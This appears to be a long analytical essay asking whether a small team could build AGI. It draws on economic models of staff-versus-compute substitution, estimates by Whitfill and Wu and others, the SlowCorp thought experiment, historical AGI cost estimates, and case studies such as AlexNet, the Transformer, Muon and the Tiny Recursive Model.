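There is no strong reason to set a at exactly 0.5. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a should equal the share of research spending that goes on staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With a at one third and s at 1, a laboratory with a fiftieth of the staff has an output of 0.27, and one with a fiftieth of the compute has an output of 0.07. With these values, a small team would lose more output from a shortage of compute than from a proportionally equal shortage of staff.

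The effect of talent also depends on what talented people do better. If they work faster, multiplying L by five is right. If they choose better experiments, they also get more out of each chip, and talent should multiply the whole of Y. The laboratory with a fiftieth of the staff and equal compute would then have an output of 1.63, 0.71 or 0.20, depending on s, and would beat its rival if s were 2. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats research taste the second way. The choice between the two treatments can matter as much as the value of s, and no measurement settles it.

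Duplicated work also helps the small laboratory. If λ is 0.5 for staff, a laboratory with a fiftieth of the people has about a seventh of the effective staff. Without any advantage in talent, its output is then 0.47, 0.38 or 0.25.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula also gives implausible results at the extremes. If s is 2, a laboratory with equal compute and no staff has an output of 0.25, which is most of the 0.33 in the first row of the table. Unless AI systems do the research, chips without people produce nothing, so s can't stay at 2 as staff falls to zero. The 0.33 is doubtful because a fiftieth of the staff is already close to zero.

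A much larger omission is that the formula describes progress along a known route, whereas a key insight can change what the inputs are worth. Suppose the small laboratory with a fiftieth of both inputs and fivefold talent discovers a method that makes its compute a hundred times as effective. C rises from 0.02 to 2. Output rises from 0.04 to 0.45 if s is 1, and from 0.03 to 0.19 if s is 0.5. The laboratory still trails its rival because it is now short of staff.

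But an insight could also change a or r, which would make the old numbers useless. The switch from Lenat's hand-entered rules to training on text, for example, sharply reduced the weight on labour. If Byrnes is right about a missing core of intelligence, we can infer very little from a formula fitted to work on LLMs about what the core will need once somebody has it. A company on the wrong route could also have an enormous Y and never reach AGI.

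There are also thresholds, since a team that can pay for only half of the final training run doesn't get a working AGI. And Y counts only what a laboratory discovers for itself, while real laboratories read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. If a rival's methods leak, a team that discovers only 4% as much as the rival falls behind much more slowly than it would if it relied on its own discoveries.

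### Estimates from four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate s for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI systems that improve themselves, but s also matters for a small human team.

They estimated s from how companies' use of compute varies with prices. If compute gets ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs should raise its compute per person by a factor of 10^s. That means no change if s is 0, a tenfold increase if s is 1 and a hundredfold increase if s is 2. So they regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices, and took the slope as their estimate of s.

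The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gives 27 company-years. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Some wages come from financial statements, and the rest from sources such as job postings and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's estimates for published models.

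Whitfill and Wu estimated s at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had increased their compute per person by a larger factor than its relative price had fallen. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and the small laboratory in the worked example would do rather well.

They then tried a different idea of what researchers need. As models grow, an experiment has to grow too if its result is to apply to them. The input that matters may therefore be the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, rather than the raw number of operations. They defined this as

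E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for extrapolation. If researchers can trust the results of experiments at a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000 and they get a thousand times as many experiments from the same chips. The scaling laws and μP rules that theorists work on are, in effect, ways to raise x.

With E in place of C, the estimate of s was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative s is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An s of zero would mean that people and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

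#### Why the answers are opposite

Both estimates use the same 27 company-years, but the price of compute falls in one and rises in the other. A unit of compute became much cheaper, but the largest training runs grew faster than prices fell, so an experiment near that size became more expensive. For example, if chips get ten times cheaper while the largest model takes a hundred times as much compute, the experiment costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were substituting towards it, but if it was getting more expensive, they apparently couldn't do without it.

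Whitfill and Wu don't choose firmly between the two. The data for raw compute are better, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The estimate for experiments has a serious weakness, though. Companies rarely report how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments at one third throughout, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) comes partly from this assumption, and the estimate depends on how headcount changed.

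The estimate for raw compute also varies with the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes.

#### Guesses and later work

Before this attempt, people mostly used estimates from other industries. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. With that value, the laboratory with a fiftieth of the staff in the worked example would have an output of 0.07. If a is 0.5 and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour would make research only about six times as fast. Davidson thinks r is probably closer to zero for AI research, and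 the limit is very sensitive to r. An r of −0.2 would raise it to 32 times. Factories are also a poor guide to research because researchers can often redesign an experiment to need less compute, whereas a worker can't redesign a lorry to need only a fraction of a driver.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses an r of −0.155 between coding labour and the compute for experiments, which corresponds to an s of about 0.87. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that making Anthropic's researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the company's overall rate of research and development. That fits an s of 1 and an a of about 0.55. Both estimates are informed judgements rather than experimental results.

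Whitfill and Wu have since written a 2026 paper on self-improving AI with Cunningham and six others, which describes their earlier findings on substitution as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute for experiments out of its model, though it acknowledges that this compute could limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2023 and 2025, staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. This hiring is only weak evidence that staff and compute are complements. Companies that could easily replace people with chips might have hired less, but the laboratories also had far more money and customers each year, which could explain the hiring.

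Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would provide the best evidence but is expensive. They suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human researchers, or surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The doubling in the survey is too small a change to distinguish between values of s. With a at 0.5, twice the researchers would raise output by 46% if s is 2, by 41% if it is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5. A manager probably couldn't tell these apart. Ten times the researchers would multiply output by 4.3, 3.2 or 1.8, respectively. Those differences would be much easier to notice, but nobody has managed a laboratory through such a change with its compute held fixed. The METR guess has the same limitation, because an s of 2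 with an a of 0.5 would fit it about as well.

### Where the compute goes

The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, everything else took nine times as much as those runs.

The two probably measure different things. The press reports gave $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for research compute, and Epoch AI says it isn't clear what this division means. Since Epoch AI puts the final training runs at only about $500 million, much of the $3 billion presumably paid for experiments or for models that OpenAI never released. A constant error of this kind wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's slopes, because multiplying all the research compute by 27 only shifts the regression line up. But if the true ratio changed as the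 companies grew, both estimates could be wrong.

Experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of the operations performed. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during research, while people wait between runs, restart failed jobs and look for bugs. If experiments used their chips half as efficiently as final runs do, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would perform about 18% of the operations.

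Even so, the figures suggest how a small laboratory can stay in business. Dividing the rest of each company's research and development compute by the amount used for final runs gives roughly the number of times the company could have repeated those runs at full size.

| Company | Research and development compute over a year | Everything else ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.4 |
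| Z.ai | $216 million | 7.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 3.4 |

Z.ai spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, but could afford about three quarters as many experiments when each laboratory's experiments are at the scale of its own models. Some of the money paid for synthetic training data, so the true numbers of experiments are lower. In the version of the formula that counts experiments, a laboratory can avoid a shortage by building smaller models.

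Results from small experiments have to hold at whatever scale AGI turns out to need. In a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay on research speed, one commenter guesses that leading companies test new methods with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute, because so many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. A hundredth of Grok 4's training run is 5×10²⁴ FLOP. At Denain and Wu's assumed rental prices and chip efficiencies, one experiment of that size would cost between $6 million and $28 million. A team with $100 million could run between three and sixteen of them, so it would need very good judgment about which ones to run.

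### Eight hundred people for a week

The data can't settle the value of s, so some people have tried to estimate it using intuition. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) compare three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. All three use the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
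|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | A frontier company that has hired fast | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI systems do all the research at fifty times human speed. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is much like moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp barely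 faster, has to explain why the two steps differ.

The comparison between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is the interesting one for a small team. SlowCorp's 800 people, working for one week, do as much work as 16 people do in a year of fifty working weeks. NormalCorp has 250 times as much labour as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp. If s is 1 and a is 0.4, the formula gives a factor of 9 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 23 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. These are close to Greenblatt's guesses of 10 and 20, although the formula ignores differences in quality and duplicated work.

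But the view that the essay challenges is internally consistent if s is below 1. With s at 0.5 and a at 0.5, SlowCorp would be about 125 times less productive than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be only twice as productive. Greenblatt and Lifland recognize this and give the example of a farmer who would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much water on the same land.

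They doubt that AI research is like this, because the field has already tried very different ratios of compute to researchers. Research compute grew more than ten-million-fold from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet came out, to 2025. The number of researchers grew much less, yet the extra compute kept being useful. They also imagine aliens who have the same chips as people but think fifty times more slowly. To the aliens, a human company would look like AutomatedCorp. Unless we have independent reason to think that returns to labour run out at human speed, we have no more basis than the aliens for saying that faster researchers wouldn't help.

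The argument from history is strong against a low s between people and raw compute. As a commenter objected, it is much weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest model, because the number of those experiments didn't grow ten-million-fold. Greenblatt replied that a company short of such experiments could aim for a smaller model. It would need a bit over four years of algorithmic progress to make up for using a thousand times less training compute, which seemed tolerable for a company making progress very quickly. The commenter agreed that this might work, but doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which aren't capable enough to learn those skills.

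That reply is less reassuring for a small team than for AutomatedCorp, because a slow-moving team that aims for a smaller model gives up the same four years and can't make them up by working faster.

Another commenter complained that SlowCorp's situation is too strange to have intuitions about. Each researcher would have 625,000 chips, and at present a large training run takes longer than the week available. AI companies have built their methods around the current ratio of people to chips. If people had always been this scarce, companies would have automated far more of the routine work of choosing settings and comparing runs, and SlowCorp would do better than if it suddenly appeared today. The commenter still expected SlowCorp to be slower, but found it very hard to guess by how much.

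This is encouraging for small teams, which can choose their methods to suit their size. A real small team would also have two advantages over SlowCorp. Sixteen people with a year can learn from one experiment before designing the next, which 800 people with a week can hardly do. And the case for a small team rests entirely on its members being exceptional, whereas SlowCorp has nobody above the median. With s at 1 and a at 0.5, sixteen people each worth five ordinary ones would reach about 14% of NormalCorp's output, compared with 6% for sixteen ordinary people.

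They would still need NormalCorp's chips to do it. At $2 an hour, ten million H100-years would cost about $175 billion.

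## What the history of AI shows about who makes progress

Whitfill and Wu's data start in 2014 and come only from companies that train neural networks. But people were estimating how much work a thinking machine would take before the field of AI had a name, and enough projects have since ended to compare those estimates with what happened.

### Estimates from 1950 to 2010

Turing (1950) proposed to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He expected computers with a memory of 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) to do fairly well at this by about 2000, and thought the main problem would be programming them. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day at that rate, they would write about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, enough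 to fill the memory.

This comes to 3,000 person-years, less than IBM spent on OS/360. But that covers only the typing, by sixty people who already know what to write, work every day of the year and never have to start again. Turing preferred to write a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and then teach it. He guessed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child, but warned that researchers wouldn't get the program right at the first attempt. They would have to build one, see how well it learned, and then try another.

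He didn't say how many attempts they would need, though that number matters most for the size of a team. LLMs came out of a process similar to the one he described. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with both a person and an AI model, then say which was the person. People chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. According to Altman, hundreds of people built GPT-4.5.

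*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested ten people for two months, or 1.7 person-years. It predicted "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as language use, abstraction and self-improvement. It did not promise a thinking machine by the end of the summer, though people often cite it as the height of early naivety.

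The ten never worked as a team. The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 of the $13,500 requested, and participants came and went. John McCarthy says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that they were almost certainly never all there at once, and that his hopes for the summer were "very much over optimistic". The meeting was useful, but the best work there came from three people who had done it elsewhere. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy remembers Newell and Simon as the furthest ahead, though they stayed only a few days. He got the idea of list processing from the three, and it led to his programming language Lisp.

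McCarthy's most famous estimate is that AI needs 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* gives a longer version that adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. It dates this version to 1978 and presents it as a resigned admission late in McCarthy's career, but cites no source. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces the shorter version to a 1977 article, in which McCarthy also says that "you want the Einsteins first" and that he expects the work to take between five and 500 years.

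McCarthy already gave the range of five to 500 years in December 1972, in notes he wrote to justify government funding for his laboratory. He also wrote that AI needed a major stroke of genius, possibly more than one. If he was ever as optimistic as people say, it was before then. Muehlhauser cites a claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

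McCarthy's remark is a joke, but its order is worth taking seriously. He expected a very few people to supply the missing ideas, and then a very large number to build the machine. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. If staffing averaged 80,000 over three years, 0.3 of the project would be about 72,000 person-years. But over 90% of the money went on factories and fissile material, so if McCarthy meant only the design of the bomb, the figure would be closer to 7,000. At 2025 prices, 0.3 of the project would cost about $11 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone.

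Goertzel's estimate from 2010 is much more detailed. To build his design, CogPrime, he wanted ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, five people for robotics, five to build a virtual world and five support staff, plus himself, a long-time colleague and a business manager. At $130,000 each per year, these 33 people would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office, for a total of $25 million over five years. The result would be an "AGI toddler" that could, for example, respond sensibly when somebody asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. Goertzel thought the work might take three to eight years.

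| Estimate | Calculation | Person-years | Did it aim at full AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 60 people × 50 years | 3,000 | Roughly: a program that could pass for an adult in conversation |
| Dartmouth, 1955 | 10 people × 2 months | 1.7 | No: an advance on one or more problems |
| McCarthy, 1977 | 0.3 × the Manhattan Project | 7,000–72,000, after the "Einsteins" | Yes |
| Goertzel, 2010 | 33 people × 5 years | 165 | No: a toddler, to develop further |

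The two smallest estimates were for something less than AGI. Goertzel suspected that the step from a toddler's abilities to those of a Nobel-winning scientist might not take much longer, but he didn't estimate its cost.

Others estimated only the cost. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an explosive development in science would arrive in 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion. In late 1998 Yudkowsky put the low end for a superhuman AI at about $1 billion, which he called a "Pure Intuitive figure". At $100,000 per person-year, that would pay for 10,000 person-years. Less than two years later, he was planning to build one with a small private team.

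All these figures are small compared with the work already done on AI. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimated in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that people had put at least a million person-years into AI research. That doesn't refute the smaller estimates, because very little of that work followed any of these plans.

### A plan that nobody paid for

Nobody gave Goertzel the $25 million, so it would be unfair to count the lack of a toddler-level AI in 2015 as a failed prediction. The investors' refusal isn't much evidence against the plan either. Goertzel complained that when they consulted a local AI professor, they usually heard that human-level AI was centuries away, and a professor who believed that would have rejected even a good plan.

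But we can still check a plan like this for warning signs. Goertzel wrote that he and his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of the design. He also wrote that his answer about the cost had hardly changed in five years and probably wouldn't change much in the next five. An estimate of the remaining work should fall as people do the work. Goertzel explained that they had mostly built the parts that were useful for his company's commercial projects, rather than those AGI needed most. That is plausible, but it means the 40% is a poor measure of how close they were.

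He had also already led a team of about the right size. His company Webmind had 45 people working on AGI between 1998 and 2001, which could have amounted to as much as 135 person-years, not far short of the 165 he later asked for. Webmind collapsed in 2001 without producing a toddler-level AGI. Goertzel says it taught him a lot, including what not to do, so the second attempt he wanted funded might well have gone better.

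More money came in December 2017, when SingularityNET, a company Goertzel co-founded, raised $36 million by selling digital tokens. Much of it was for an online marketplace for AI services, so this isn't a clean test of the 2010 plan. SingularityNET also supported OpenCog, the open-source project implementing CogPrime. OpenCog's developers eventually decided to rebuild the software from scratch as OpenCog Hyperon. If they had to replace the foundations ten years after the 2010 plan, five years would probably have been too short, even with full funding.

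The 2010 budget also left only about $700,000 a year for computers and the office. If giving an AI a toddler's abilities takes as much compute as LLMs use, Goertzel's 33 people would have failed however good they were.

### Large failures and small ones

Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and translate between languages, and spent about $400 million on it. The project's central institute, ICOT, started with about 40 researchers and grew to around 100, while engineers at Japan's large electronics companies built the machines. ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

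The project reached the low end of its speed target of 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, but it didn't achieve the conversation or the translation. By then ordinary workstations had become so fast that few people wanted special hardware for logic. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow programs, so it may be wrong to count the project as a failed attempt at AGI. But it shows that a team can meet its engineering targets and still be nowhere near an intelligent machine.

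Lenat's Cyc was a large project that a fairly small team worked on for 39 years. By the time Lenat died in 2023, it had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and contained tens of millions of facts and rules. He had expected it to start learning mainly by reading in the mid-1990s, but people were still entering knowledge by hand decades later.

The Singularity Institute also failed to build the seed AI it had planned in 2000. It turned instead to the theory of how to make AGI safe, and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Rodney Brooks counted 93 publications, talks and reports between 2001 and 2018 by an unnamed group that matches MIRI's description. He noted that 36 of them were predictions of when AGI would arrive, and thought the total was about what an average professor with some students would produce. The comparison is harsh, and it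 isn't relevant to a group that was no longer trying to build anything.

Team size probably didn't decide the outcome of the larger projects, Fifth Generation and Cyc, or the smaller ones, Webmind and OpenCog. In all four, people designed by hand much of how the system would represent knowledge and reason about it. If that was the wrong approach, a thousand people would have failed with it just as ten would. Training large neural networks, the approach that eventually worked, had only a small following in the 1990s and 2000s. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and their students kept working on it with modest grants.

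Money and staff didn't help ICOT discover that its approach was wrong. Its ten-year plan may even have made that approach harder to abandon.

### Who built the systems that worked

The papers behind today's systems list their contributors, and most report the hardware used for training.

| System | Year | People named on the paper | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 2 for five to six days |
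| AlphaGo | 2016 | 20 | 50 for about four weeks |
| Transformer (larger version) | 2017 | 8 | 8 for three and a half days |
| First GPT | 2018 | 4 | 8 for a month |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 280 | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | About 1,350 | Not disclosed |

AlexNet is the best case for a small team. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it in a competition to identify what was in photographs. The correct answer was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry. They trained it on two graphics cards meant for video games. The basic idea was more than twenty years old: LeCun and his colleagues had used a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989. The three mainly added size, very efficient code and a few tricks that made a large network trainable.

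The AlexNet team also needed ImageNet, a public collection of photographs that nearly 49,000 online workers had helped to label for another group. ImageNet counts as an off-the-shelf input, so the team size is still three. But a small team can only work this way if someone else has already collected the data it needs.

The Transformer and the first GPT show how much an idea can differ from the systems people later build on it. Eight people at Google developed the Transformer to translate text. Even a year of full-time work by all of them would be only eight person-years. They built on attention, a method for giving more weight to some words than others, which three other researchers had introduced in 2014. Four people at OpenAI then trained a Transformer to predict the text of about 7,000 books and showed that it could afterwards learn many language tasks from relatively few examples.

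The first GPT contained much of the principle behind GPT-4, but it couldn't hold a useful conversation. GPT-4 took another five years, about seventy times as many named contributors and far more compute. This strongly supports the claim that a small group can find a key insight. It counts against the claim that a small group could build the first AGI, unless AGI needs much less engineering after the insight than GPT-4 did.

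AlphaGo lies in between. Its team of twenty did build the complete system, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can score millions of its own games without human help. Building a program that can play one game is a much smaller job than building one that can do office work.

All of these teams except AlexNet's also belonged to well-funded laboratories. The eight at Google could use the company's chips and software and get help from colleagues. The four at OpenAI were part of an organisation of roughly a hundred people that was ready to spend millions on the next version once theirs worked. An independent group of four that made the same discovery would have needed to publish it, raise money or join a company, any of which would have given larger rivals time to catch up.

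### One or two people since 2024

Individuals still find things that frontier laboratories want. In October 2024 Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, introduced Muon, an optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that sets how far each parameter moves at every step of training. AdamW, the usual one, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, while Muon treats all the parameters that connect one layer to the next as a single matrix.

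Any matrix of proposed changes can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V describe independent directions and S gives the strength of the change in each. A few directions tend to dominate, and the network barely learns from the rest. Muon replaces every strength in S with 1 and takes the step UVᵀ, which is equally large in all directions. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 1% to the compute.

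Jordan tested the Muon optimizer in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and cut the record time by a factor of 1.35. OpenAI hired him. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot reported that, with two modifications, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW for the same result. That July Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. At that size some of the network's internal values grew out of control, and Moonshot had to invent another fix.

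Other researchers found much smaller gains. In September 2025 Kaiyue Wen and three colleagues at Stanford compared optimisers after carefully tuning each one. The best optimisers of Muon's type were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Jordan also had six co-authors on his write-up, and the method is closely related to Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018. One person with a few chips can find an improvement like this, but making it work on a frontier model took a company with thousands of chips.

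An even humbler example came from a Reddit user called bloc97, who in June 2023 posted a trick for getting a model to handle longer texts than it was trained on. With three others, bloc97 developed it into a method named YaRN, which OpenAI used in the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

The Tiny Recursive Model is more ambitious. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, published it alone in October 2025. It has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as a very large LLM. It starts with a rough answer to a puzzle, then runs the same two-layer network repeatedly to update its internal state and improve the answer. She reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several leading LLMs of the time did worse. The organisation that runs the tests measured 40% and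 6% on puzzles it keeps private, and gave her its top paper prize for 2025.

This supports the view of people like Bach that intelligence should be compact, because a tiny network can solve puzzles that systems with a hundred thousand times as many parameters could not. But it can't read an instruction or write a sentence, and somebody has to train a new copy for each kind of puzzle. Its training data also includes many altered versions of the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. The idea wasn't hers alone, since she had improved on another small group's model, which was more complicated and about four times the size. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the open-ended tasks an AGI would have to handle.

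### A few large ideas or many small ones?

Most of these inventions save a factor of two or less. Across the field as a whole, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction attributes most of the gains up to 2023 to two changes that help most at large scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group, extrapolates to the 2025 frontier and estimates that improvements that work equally well at any scale account for less than 10% of the total.

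Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show why this matters. People usually write a system's capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A small team with ten times better algorithms can then make do with a tenth of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only up to the level of compute available to use them. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. That second improvement would raise capability a hundredfold in a laboratory with a T of 1,000. A small team with little compute could therefore discover a much better algorithm and be unable to tell, because it would see no gain in capability.

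Reality is less extreme, since the Transformer already beat its predecessor at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why the gains might depend on scale. Companies kept increasing their compute, so they looked for algorithms that could use it. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers might have found more methods that work well without more of it. If they are right, there may be good ideas for small systems that large laboratories have had little reason to look for.

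The contest in which Jordan tested Muon gives this suggestion some support. In May 2024, training the model took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. By January 2025, volunteers had set about twenty records and cut the time to just under three minutes. Muon's 1.35-fold gain accounts for only about 11% of this fifteenfold gain on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from many small improvements by different people. But the model was very small, some of the improvements made the chips run faster instead of making the network learn from less, and the starting point wasn't carefully tuned. The fifteenfold figure therefore probably overstates how much was left to find.

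Progress in other areas of computing also looks gradual. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Katja Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In these areas, better algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study whose estimate Gundlach and colleagues re-examined, cites a test in which modern logic-puzzle programs on old computers solved about as many puzzles as old programs on modern computers. The study also notes that some areas hardly improve.

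A smooth curve suggests that a small team that stopped to develop one idea in private would have missed a steady flow of improvements from everyone else. The curve doesn't rule out big ideas, because a new idea usually starts out rough and others take years to improve it.

#### What the studies leave out

Gundlach and colleagues studied only the first stage of training. Byrnes also put several techniques from later stages in a category of changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that they can be, because a small model trained with these techniques can match a much larger one trained without them. In 2022, for example, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

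If the commenter is right, the list of large ideas should include training on human feedback and training on automatically scored tasks. That would strengthen the case that a few ideas matter most. But using both ideas takes a lot of work that divides well among many people, such as writing the tasks, building the scorers and rating the answers.

The estimates of overall speed are also less reliable than they look. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three that agree closely but measure different things. Epoch AI estimated the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. The threefold figure from Gundlach and another group of colleagues comes from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

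MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025, including the later stages of training. A commenter replied that a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive this result because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, which left plenty of room to match them with less. The commenter expected that excluding these models would give a figure close to older estimates.

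Both could be right about different things. If a leader reaches a new capability wastefully, followers can copy it within a year at a small fraction of the cost, which makes the copying claim more plausible. But that saving doesn't mean frontier methods are improving sixtyfold, so a small team trying to reach a capability first can't count on it.

### How the record can mislead

The Transformer paper was one of 3,240 submitted to a single conference in 2017, and the organisers accepted 679 of them. Most came from small groups, and very few changed the field. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, but any given group of eight researchers has only a tiny chance of producing the next Transformer. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, made a similar point in 1963, when he compared AI research to drilling for oil in unproven places, with "many dry holes, a few gushers".

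Grace warned of a similar bias in her own estimates of progress. She called them optimistic because people notice the problems that are improving quickly, and because problems that are easy to measure probably improve faster. Which failures people remember is also biased. The Fifth Generation project is well known in the field because it was so large, while a two-person project that failed in 1985 would be forgotten. Famous successes and famous failures therefore both make small teams look better, compared with large ones, than they are.

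Forecasts are no more representative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He suspects that many early researchers were more cautious than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write down their views.

Counting authors is a poor way to measure effort. Gundlach and colleagues describe what each of the seven people named on their paper did. One designed and ran the experiments, did the main analysis and led the writing. Another contributed mathematics and some of the text, a third collected the list of innovations, and four mostly advised. Seven authors could easily mean two person-years of work. Similarly, some of Gemini's 1,350 authors may have spent only a few weeks on it. But author lists usually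 leave out hired data labellers, whom a fair count of the team should include.

Author lists have also grown partly because customs about whom to list have changed. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names 3,295 people, more than twice as many as the first Gemini report, but that doesn't mean the new model took more than twice the work. A count of full-time staff for each month of a project would be a much better measure of effort, but laboratories don't publish one.

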